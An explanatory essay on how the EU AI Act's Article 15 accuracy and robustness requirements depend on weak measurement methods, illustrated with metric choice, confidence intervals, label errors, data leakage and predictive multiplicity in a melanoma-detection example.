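# Measuring the accuracy and robustness of AI systems, and what weak methods mean for regulation

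## What does the law require, and who is meant to fill in the details?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its heavier duties start later. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, places light duties or none on most systems, and places stricter duties on a class of "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, or if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety part of such a product. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. High-risk systems must, among other things, be accurate and robust. The practical effect of that duty depends on how well accuracy and robustness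 can be measured.

From 2 December 2027, a company that sells software for ranking job applications will have to state, in the instructions it gives employers who buy it, how accurate the software is and which measure of accuracy the figure refers to. The level must also be "appropriate", but the Act sets no accuracy figure for any system and no test procedure. The technical standards that should supply a procedure are mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The company might therefore get 91% on one test and 78% on another, and have no rule in the law or in a finished accuracy standard for deciding which test counts or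 whether either score is good enough.

To test its software, the company needs test data, such as past applications that the software did not learn from. Each application comes with an answer that the testers treat as correct (the "ground truth"), for example an experienced recruiter's verdict. A metric is the formula that turns the software's answers into a score. The simplest metric is the share of all predictions that are correct. Engineers usually call this "accuracy", but "statistical accuracy" is the safer name because the legal term is broader and covers how well a system does its job on whatever metric suits that job. Statistical accuracy can mislead badly. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone scores 95%. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems. Robustness is a system's ability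 to keep its performance when inputs or conditions change in stated ways, for instance when applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, or when one of them hides text in the file to fool the ranking.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity all sit in one article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the text with its current dates of application.

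Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that providers (roughly, the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 8, what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain as long as it is acceptable.

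Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article against the machine-learning literature and find further gaps in this sentence. The Act does not define "lifecycle" and elsewhere uses "lifetime", so it is unclear whether the duty covers the design phase or only the years of operation. It does not define "consistent" either. Machine-learning researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, meaning how far the score varies from its average. Some variation is unavoidable, because training starts from random values and data samples differ by chance, and how much is too much depends on the context. Low variance also does not imply high accuracy. A CV ranker that gets 60% right every month has zero variance, so a duty of consistency achieves little until somebody sets the required level of accuracy.

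Paragraph 2 puts a duty on the European Commission, the EU's executive, and none on providers. To address "the technical aspects of how to measure" accuracy and robustness, the Commission must encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page gives the lawmakers' reasoning, which draws a comparison with the EU's directives on weighing and measuring instruments. Recitals explain an EU law but are not strictly binding. The comparison is most useful for showing what some AI measurements lack. Two inspectors with the same reference weight should get the same answer from a shop scale, but no such reference exists for judging whether a job applicant is suitable.

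Paragraph 2 is decent evidence that in 2024 the lawmakers saw no accepted way of measuring accuracy and robustness across the whole range of systems they were regulating, since legislators do not usually call for the development of something they already have. The lack of a method in the statute means little by itself, because EU product laws routinely leave test methods to technical standards, but here the lawmakers also added a separate call for methods. The wording is compatible with good methods in some fields and none in others. The duty is also soft, since it is only to "encourage" and has no deadline.

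Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". The Act does not define accuracy, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which tells the European standards bodies what to write, defines it as the capability of a system "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one possible metric among several. Its definition is very close to what the Act elsewhere calls "performance", the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. So nobody can report accuracy in the legal sense without first saying what the task is. For a CV ranker, people could already disagree about whether the task is to find the candidates recruiters would have picked or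 those who would do the job well.

Nolte and colleagues interpret paragraph 3 as leaving the choice of metric to the provider. They add that the Act's annex on technical documentation points to at least two measurements, one for the system's intended purpose overall and one for the particular groups of people on whom it will be used. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use the term "fairness hacking" for picking the fairness measure on which one's model looks best, and a provider could do the same with accuracy. Because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed test data, a metric chosen to make the system look accurate may also make it look robust. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but this is a weak safeguard. The Commission evidently wants the standards to be stricter, as its request calls for specifications that oblige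 providers to "reliably measure and validate" the metrics and levels they choose, taking into account the risks for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Paragraph 4 covers unintended failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The paragraph mentions redundancy as one option, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, providers must also eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. Suppose the CV ranker retrains every month on how its recommended candidates turned out. It gets no data on the candidates it rejected, so each new batch of training data reflects its old preferences, and a mistaken preference can become entrenched. A system that has stopped learning can also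 be affected if its outputs change the population it is later used on. Paragraph 4 does not mention that case, but Nolte and colleagues think paragraph 1 may still cover it.

"As resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 sounds stricter than "appropriate" in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as the specific version of paragraph 1. For robustness, they take the appropriate level to be the highest possible one, with due regard to the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements. This reading makes the requirement considerably less strict, because the provider balances these considerations first and then determines what is possible within that balance.

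Paragraph 5 is about attackers. Systems must withstand outsiders who exploit a weakness in order to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works, and the technical defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. The lawmakers list several attacks peculiar to AI:

- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components that developers use in training;
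- adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the system err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

The list ends with "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues find no established equivalent for this term in machine-learning research, and they propose reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

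### Accident and attack

Nolte and colleagues read the Act as separating robustness (paragraph 4) from cybersecurity (paragraph 5) by intent, with robustness meaning protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity meaning protection against deliberate ones. Machine learning engineers use "robustness" for both, and they call resistance to deliberately altered inputs "adversarial robustness", which falls under cybersecurity in the Act. A provider who runs a single robustness test that mixes blurred images with crafted attacks will have to sort the results under two legal headings.

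The legal split is fairly recent. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission first assigned it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. The split also fits poorly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which includes accidents among cyber threats. This matters because, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the 2019 law can count towards the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, even though the two laws use different definitions.

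Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is slightly stricter than the duty in paragraph 5, because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" rather than just "resilient". They suggest the reason is that faults are mostly within the provider's control and attackers are not. This is debatable. "As possible" could instead be read as a concession that paragraph 5 lacks, which would make the robustness duty less strict. The paper's own examples of ordinary disturbances also include an upgrade to a new X-ray machine, which changes the images that reach the software, and the software's provider has no more control over a hospital's purchases than over a hacker.

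Another mismatch is that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while machine-learning research mostly tests models, the trained components at their core. A system may also include sensors, databases, a user interface, and steps that clean the input or filter the output. Nolte and colleagues conclude that each component needs its own assessment, and that aggregating the results then gives the system's overall performance. Aggregation is difficult because the components depend on one another. For example, a filter that catches the model's mistakes in the laboratory may miss them once a sensor's readings start to drift.

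### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Article 15 contains no numbers, in line with long-standing EU practice. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that, since 1985, EU product legislation under the "New Approach" has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The legislation states what a product must achieve, and experts outside the legislature specify how to achieve it and how to check that it has been achieved.

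Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, established in June 2021, drafts them. The Commission then checks each finished text against the Act and its own request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to build its own case that its levels of accuracy and robustness are appropriate. Until a standard on the subject exists, every provider has to do this.

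A clause in a technical standard can therefore settle, for most practical purposes, what Article 15 means, and the European Commission has limited control over the drafting. In the same reply, the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven process based on consensus. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, and it can reject a finished standard, but it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the text fits the law. The reply answered a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. The group objects that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had told the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing those affiliations.

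In its request for standards, the European Commission asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and for metrics specific to certain kinds of system where justified. For robustness, it refers the drafters to paragraph 4 rather than giving its own definition. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, warned that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full detail how to measure them. It saw their main role as setting general requirements to ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are demonstrably appropriate. If standards work this way, the choice of thresholds will pass from lawmakers to standards bodies and then, for many systems, to providers.

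Most providers of systems with a sensitive use will also check their own work. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit, follow an "internal control" procedure without a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor). (Biometric systems, in point 1, have stricter rules.) So the CV company chooses the metric, sets the level, runs the test and signs off the result. A national authority may challenge the result afterwards, but will have the same trouble finding something to measure it against.

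Makers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers therefore can't skip the outside assessor unless a standard or common specification covers accuracy. Common specifications are substitute rules that the Commission may adopt itself under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 41*.

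### Two meanings of "state of the art"

Article 8 ties the appropriate level to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the requirement depends on what that phrase means, and readers from machine learning can easily misread it. To a researcher, a state-of-the-art system is the one with the best published result, often on a particular benchmark, and another system can overtake it within weeks. The legal meaning is more conservative. In its request, the European Commission defines the term as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, which rests on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and which practitioners accept as good practice. The latest research does not necessarily count if it is still experimental.

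Even official writers switch between the two meanings. When the JRC urges standards writers to consider "state-of-the-art AI techniques and modern AI system architectures", it plainly means the newest ones, such as generative AI, and it notes that existing international standards do not address many modern systems.

The legal meaning mostly favours providers, since the CV company does not have to match the top of a leaderboard. But "generally acknowledged" is only a usable standard where good practice has had time to settle. An authority can then point to the agreed way of testing a system and ask why a provider departed from it. If practitioners do not agree on how to test, no method is generally acknowledged, and the appropriate level of accuracy is whatever the provider can defend.

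### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and a year later for regulated products. But the standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Under this proposal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates.

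The outcome is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products, a delay of twelve months. In recital 40 the European Parliament and Council give their reasons: the late arrival of standards, common specifications and alternative guidance, together with the slow creation of national authorities, put the effective start of the rules at risk and threatened to raise costs significantly. Missing standards were thus an official cause of the delay, though one of several. The recital does not explain why the standards were late, so it cannot show that the difficulty of measuring AI systems was to blame. (The JRC pointed in 2024 to trouble reaching consensus on what the standards should cover.)

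In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only gave the EU more time. This is largely true of Article 15, whose wording the amending regulation does not change. The regulation does add a shortcut in Article 42(3) for the cybersecurity requirement: systems that already meet certain conditions under the EU's law on products with digital elements count as meeting it. There is no comparable shortcut for accuracy or robustness.

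The delay can exempt existing products for longer than the dates suggest. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A CV ranker that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay there for some time without any declared accuracy level. One that arrives a month later will need the declaration whether or not JTC 21 has finished the standards, because the dates no longer depend on them. In recital 40, the lawmakers ask the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are in place "in due time".

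## When is a system accurate enough, and how much testing shows it?

There is no finished accuracy standard to follow, so a provider must decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) split this decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them against each other, how to measure them, and what score to accept. They argue that each choice is partly technical and partly a judgment about which errors people should have to live with.

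Their example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Under the AI Act, such software would probably be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Its accuracy is easier to measure than that of software that ranks job applicants, because a pathologist can examine a removed mole under a microscope and usually provide a right answer to score the software against.

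### Choosing a metric

Suppose 100,000 people have their moles checked and 200 of them have melanoma. A detector catches 90% of the melanomas and clears 90% of the people without one. It produces 180 true positives (TP, melanomas it flags), 20 false negatives (FN, melanomas it misses), 89,820 true negatives (TN, healthy people it clears) and 9,980 false positives (FP, healthy people it flags). The baseline for comparison is a program that outputs "benign" for every picture without analyzing it.

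| Metric | Formula | Detector | Always "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone tested | 90% | 99.8% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1.8% | undefined (it flags nobody) |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 90% | 50% |

Like the CV software that rejects everyone, the program that never finds a cancer has a high statistical accuracy, almost ten percentage points above the detector's. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the sick and the healthy equal weight, however many people are in each group. The detector's own weakness shows only in its precision, since about one in 56 of the 10,160 people it flags has melanoma.

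Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, the same score as the program that always answers "benign". According to the Associated Press headline they cite, the app achieves that rate "in ruling out cancer", which could refer to another metric, the share of "benign" answers that are correct. The detector above scores 99.98% on that metric, even though it misses 20 cancers. Someone who reads only "99.8% accurate" can't tell which metric was used. The AI Act requires providers to explain in their technical documentation why their metrics suit the system, and a provider that relied on statistical accuracy here should find that hard.

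Precision is easy to misreport by accident, because it depends on how common the disease is. If the developers test the same detector on a collection in which half the pictures show melanoma, its precision is 90%, even though its recall and specificity haven't changed. A declared precision means little unless the provider also states how common melanoma was in the test data and how common it is among the people who will use the product.

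### Weighing a missed cancer against a false alarm

Many detectors produce a risk score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the software sends a person to a dermatologist. (AUROC, a popular metric, covers all cut-offs at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole.) A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. Suppose that at a higher cut-off the same detector has 60% recall and 99% specificity. It now finds 120 of the 200 melanomas and raises 998 false alarms instead of 9,980. Is that better or worse?

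One way to decide is to combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β set to 1, precision and recall count equally, and the low cut-off scores 3.5% against 18.2% for the high one. A larger β gives recall more weight. At β = 2, which people often read as making recall twice as important, the high cut-off still scores 31.3% against 8.2% for the low one, even though it misses 80 cancers. The low cut-off scores higher only when β is above about 9. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β on the balance is non-linear. Even a developer who knows exactly how much more recall matters will therefore find it hard to turn that into a β, and an auditor will find it harder still to infer the developer's priorities from the β.

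Expected cost is more transparent:

Expected cost per person = (cost of a miss × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP) / everyone tested

If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, we only have to choose how many units a missed cancer counts as. The table gives the total harm for all 100,000 people, with the lowest figure in each row in bold.

| One missed cancer counts as | Call everyone benign | High cut-off | Low cut-off | Refer everyone |
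|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | **1,000** | 1,398 | 10,080 | 99,800 |
| 50 false alarms | 10,000 | **4,998** | 10,980 | 99,800 |
| 500 false alarms | 100,000 | 40,998 | **19,980** | 99,800 |
| 5,000 false alarms | 1,000,000 | 400,998 | 109,980 | **99,800** |

The best option is different in each row. If a missed cancer is judged to be as bad as fewer than about 8 false alarms, it is best not to use the detector at all. From about 8 to 150 false alarms, the high cut-off is best, and from about 150 to 4,500, the low one is. Above that, the dermatologists should see everybody. Choosing by statistical accuracy amounts to treating a missed cancer as equal to one false alarm.

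How many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer? A false alarm means an unnecessary appointment, some worry and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer may mean a death, or a delay until someone else notices the mole. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a number exists is a moral position, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. That is fair, but a hospital still has to set a cut-off. If it chooses the high one over the low one, it is acting as though a missed cancer were less bad than 150 false alarms, whether or not anyone has written that down.

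A provider can also report recall and precision separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that separate figures give the hospital and the authorities more information and make the provider's priorities easier to see. They add that somebody still has to weigh the two metrics later, when setting a minimum for each and deciding which minimum should be stricter.

### How much does a score prove?

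So far the example has assumed that the detector's true recall is 90%, but testers never know the true recall. They know that the detector caught 180 of the 200 melanomas in their sample, and with another sample it might have caught 174 or 186. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated a study many times with fresh samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

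For a proportion p measured on n cases, the textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For sensitivity, n is the number of melanomas, so detecting 180 out of 200 gives an interval from about 86% to 94%. The 99,800 healthy people don't narrow that interval, but they do determine specificity to within about 0.2 points. The study therefore measures the rate of false alarms much more precisely than the rate of missed cancers. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many melanomas.

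With small samples, the method of calculating the interval matters too. Had the detector caught 18 of 20 melanomas, the textbook formula would give an interval from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 70% to 97%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the common methods on 24 medical-imaging tasks by checking how often their intervals contained the true score. Depending on the task, the metric and the way of averaging, a method needed anything from a few dozen to several thousand cases before its intervals were reliable. Averages that give every disease category equal weight needed more cases than averages that pool all patients. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI medical devices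 for approval, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act does not mention intervals.

Researchers usually leave out confidence intervals. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) surveyed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference. More than half of the papers did not assess how much their results varied, and only one gave confidence intervals.

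This undermines many claims that one system is better than another. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined the segmentation papers from that meeting and 126 papers on classification, which includes melanoma detection. Over 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods. In the classification papers, the typical lead was one percentage point of statistical accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. Supporting a lead that small would have taken at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000. For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. The estimates depend on how often two competing models get the same images right. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou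 and colleagues had to assume a value based on other data, but their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. Providers and authorities that use published results to judge what level other systems reach should therefore not read much into a gap of a point or two.

**The rule of three.** Test data is most likely to fall short when a developer wants to show that a serious error is rare. Suppose the detector catches all n melanomas in a test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n.

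Showing that a detector's miss rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 melanomas with no misses. If 200 in every 100,000 people have melanoma, testers would have to screen about 150,000 people to find that many. A single miss raises the requirement to about 475 melanomas, or nearly 240,000 people. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 melanomas without a miss.

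Testers can save a great deal of effort by taking melanomas from hospital archives instead of screening the public. This is a sound way to measure recall as long as the archived melanomas resemble the ones the software will be used to detect. If they are thicker and more obvious than those in a general screening programme, the test will overstate the software's recall. Software that does well at one hospital may also do worse at another.

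**Subgroups.** The calculations above apply separately to each group for which the AI Act's documentation rules require an accuracy figure. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) published a set of 792 suspicious moles and other skin lesions from eight German university hospitals. They recorded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Only 16 lesions came from patients known to have type IV skin or darker, and two of those were melanomas. A detector that caught both could still miss up to 78% of melanomas in that group, at 95% confidence.

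Developers often use stratified sampling, which splits the data so that the test set has the same proportions of men and women, or of sick and healthy people, as the whole dataset. This spreads scarce cases evenly but doesn't add any. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that stratifying by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. Developers without one may match each property separately, and can then unknowingly get a poor estimate of accuracy for a combination such as black women.

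### Wrong labels

A confidence interval only allows for the luck of the draw. It takes for granted that the answers used for scoring are right.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines the labels in ten of the most widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged doubtful labels, and five paid online workers then judged each flagged example (or a random sample of them, in the largest collections). About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and around 6% for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models on the two benchmarks that the paper studied closely. But the larger models had learned some of the systematic mistakes. On the mislabelled examples, they did better than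 small models when scored against the original labels and worse when scored against the corrected ones. A developer using a dataset with more label errors, as companies often do, could therefore choose the wrong model.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) later found similar problems in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin disease pictures from two online atlases. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* reports near-identical pictures with different diagnoses, and pictures of plants and animals. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses in the laboratory. Two dermatologists who checked 504 of the pictures for the collection's creators judged 3.4% mislabelled and only 69% clearly typical of the stated disease.

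Someone could correct these mistakes, but disagreement among experts is harder to resolve. Haggenmüller and colleagues asked eight experienced pathologists to diagnose the 792 lesions in their study independently. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. They agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, which are the ones doctors would most like screening to catch. In 72 cases no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided. The panel disagreed with the hospital's own pathologist in 14.9% of cases, and it judged 15 lesions that hospitals had diagnosed as invasive melanoma to be ordinary moles. All of these lesions had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to remove, so disagreement would be lower for moles in general. Still, the "ground truth" for some early melanomas is the result of a vote among pathologists who disagreed.

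Even a few wrong labels greatly distort measured recall when the disease is rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the 99,800 healthy people is recorded as having melanoma by mistake. That adds about 100 false melanomas to the 200 real ones, so a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 67%. Wrong labels also limit what the rule of three can show. If more than 1% of the melanoma labels are wrong, testing against them can't show a miss rate under 1%, however many people take part, because a perfect detector would "miss" every false melanoma.

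### Leakage

Leakage can make a test too easy. It occurs when a model benefits during testing from information it would not have in real use, most obviously when some test cases were also in its training data.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in all. They sort the causes into eight types under three broad headings:

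- The researchers did not separate the training and test data properly. They had no test set, for example, or left duplicates in both halves.
- The model used information that it should not have. One model for predicting high blood pressure took into account whether the patient was on blood-pressure drugs.
- The test data did not represent the cases that the claim was about. Researchers might claim to make predictions for new patients, for instance, and test on further images of old ones.

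They also reworked a set of studies on predicting civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had appeared to beat older statistical methods by a wide margin. Every study that made this claim had leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

By May 2024, the count had risen to 648 affected papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by Kapoor and Narayanan. In one review of research on law, 156 of 171 papers had problems. The list includes only cases where people looked for problems and found them, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all machine-learning results is affected.

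Abhishek and colleagues found that training and test data overlapped in DermaMNIST, a popular dermatology benchmark. It contains 10,015 images of only 7,470 separate lesions, and its makers had divided it by image, so 641 lesions had pictures in both the training and the test data. When Abhishek and colleagues moved all the pictures of those lesions into the training set, the statistical accuracy of a standard network rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, although removing the overlap would be expected to lower it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the change also gave the network more training data and a smaller, different test set. On a separate set of 1,511 test images, the same type of network scored 67.6%. The three scores for one type of network on one task span about fifteen points, and the choice of test images accounts for much of the difference.

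Kapoor and Narayanan observe that leakage often arises because researchers have access to all the data while they build the model. Machine-learning competitions avoid this by having a third party keep the test data until the end. A provider that assesses its own system under the AI Act's internal control procedure has the same access as the researchers. Even if the provider is honest, a careless split of the data is enough to produce a flattering score.

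### Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person

Even a large, clean test with correct labels measures accuracy across a population, not whether a detector is right about one patient's mole. Two detectors tested on the same 100,000 people can both be 90% accurate but wrong about different groups of 10,000, so that they disagree about 20,000 people. Which of those people get a false alarm or a missed cancer then depends on which detector the hospital bought. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It can arise even with good engineering, because developers make many arbitrary choices, down to the random numbers that start the training, and as long as some errors are unavoidable, different choices can produce errors about different people.

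Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to measure how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person. The developer trains many models, varying both the settings and the training data, and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A person's "conflict ratio" is the share of these models whose prediction for that person is in the minority. It is 0 if the models all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

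The first test used artificial data in which the right answer for half the cases was a coin toss, so a good method should find a conflict ratio of 0.5 for those cases. Ten thousand models trained on the same data behaved much alike and badly underestimated the conflict. Two hundred models, each trained on its own random resample of the data, came close to the correct ratio. The method therefore needs little enough computing power for an ordinary company to use it.

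On COMPAS, a well-known dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people. An exhaustive search that found more than two million models raised this only to 52%. These figures can overstate how much the models disagree, because a person counts even if only one model differs from the rest. The result also depends on how far below the best model's accuracy the developer lets other models fall. In an experiment on predicting whether people have a job, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which scored 77.6%. Few people would call a model that scored 68% "equally accurate". A narrower margin could reduce the number of people who receive conflicting predictions but not increase it.

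Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers to give customers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case, so that a human can take over when the ratio is high. They base this on the AI Act's documentation and transparency rules, which mention accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Given that wording, a provider could reasonably respond with figures for groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that asking customers to check every case goes beyond what the Act requires today. The tool would be a useful safeguard, at least for finding cases that the data can't decide, but it wouldn't find every error. If the training data lacked some unusual type of melanoma, all 200 models may agree that it is harmless.

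### Accurate enough compared with whom?

The last of the four choices is the acceptance threshold. The obvious starting point is to compare the software with people who do the same job, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask which people it should be compared with. The software might have to match an average dermatologist or the best one, and it might have to beat them on every metric or only on some.

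According to Haggenmüller and colleagues, even experienced dermatologists rarely achieve a recall above 80% when they examine moles with a magnifying instrument. By that standard, the detector is good enough at the low cut-off, where its recall is 90%, but not at the high one, where it is 60%. But recall alone can't show whether a detector is good enough, because software that refers everyone has a recall of 100%. A fair comparison would test dermatologists and software on the same patients and count false alarms as well.

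"Existing practice" also varies between hospitals. The local pathologists' diagnoses differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases at one of the eight German hospitals, and in 17.5% to 19.3% at the five others with enough cases to compare. The first hospital often examines doubtful lesions with a special microscope before removing them, and it requires two people to check every melanoma diagnosis. A threshold based on typical practice would allow about three times as much disagreement as one based on the best hospital. Setting the threshold at the best expert's level creates a further problem when that expert also supplied the ground truth, as in the 72 cases without a majority, because software can then at most equal the expert.

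The right comparison also depends on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, and everyone else sees a general practitioner who refers them if a mole looks suspicious. If the software replaces the yearly check, they think it has to do better than a dermatologist. If it only gives the general practitioner a second opinion, lower accuracy may be enough, because some patients get a little specialist attention they would otherwise not have. If it does something nobody did before, there is no existing practice to compare it with, so we can only ask whether the harm is acceptable.

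A minimum score also leaves open how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the minimum recall is 88%. The detector that caught 180 of 200 melanomas scored 90%, with an interval from 86% to 94%. It passes if only the score has to reach the minimum, and fails if the whole interval does. The stricter rule makes the provider compensate for a small test, either by testing on more melanomas or by building a better detector. The more lenient rule leaves patients with the risk that the detector's true recall is below 88%.

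With more patients, more accurate labels and a test set the developers haven't seen, testers could measure how many cancers the detector misses at each cut-off, how much worse it does on dark skin, and how it compares with the dermatologists at a given hospital. Even with better statistics, someone would have to make value judgments about how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth, whether every group must reach the minimum or only the average patient, and who should carry the risk when the evidence is thin. The people who make these decisions should acknowledge that they are value judgments.

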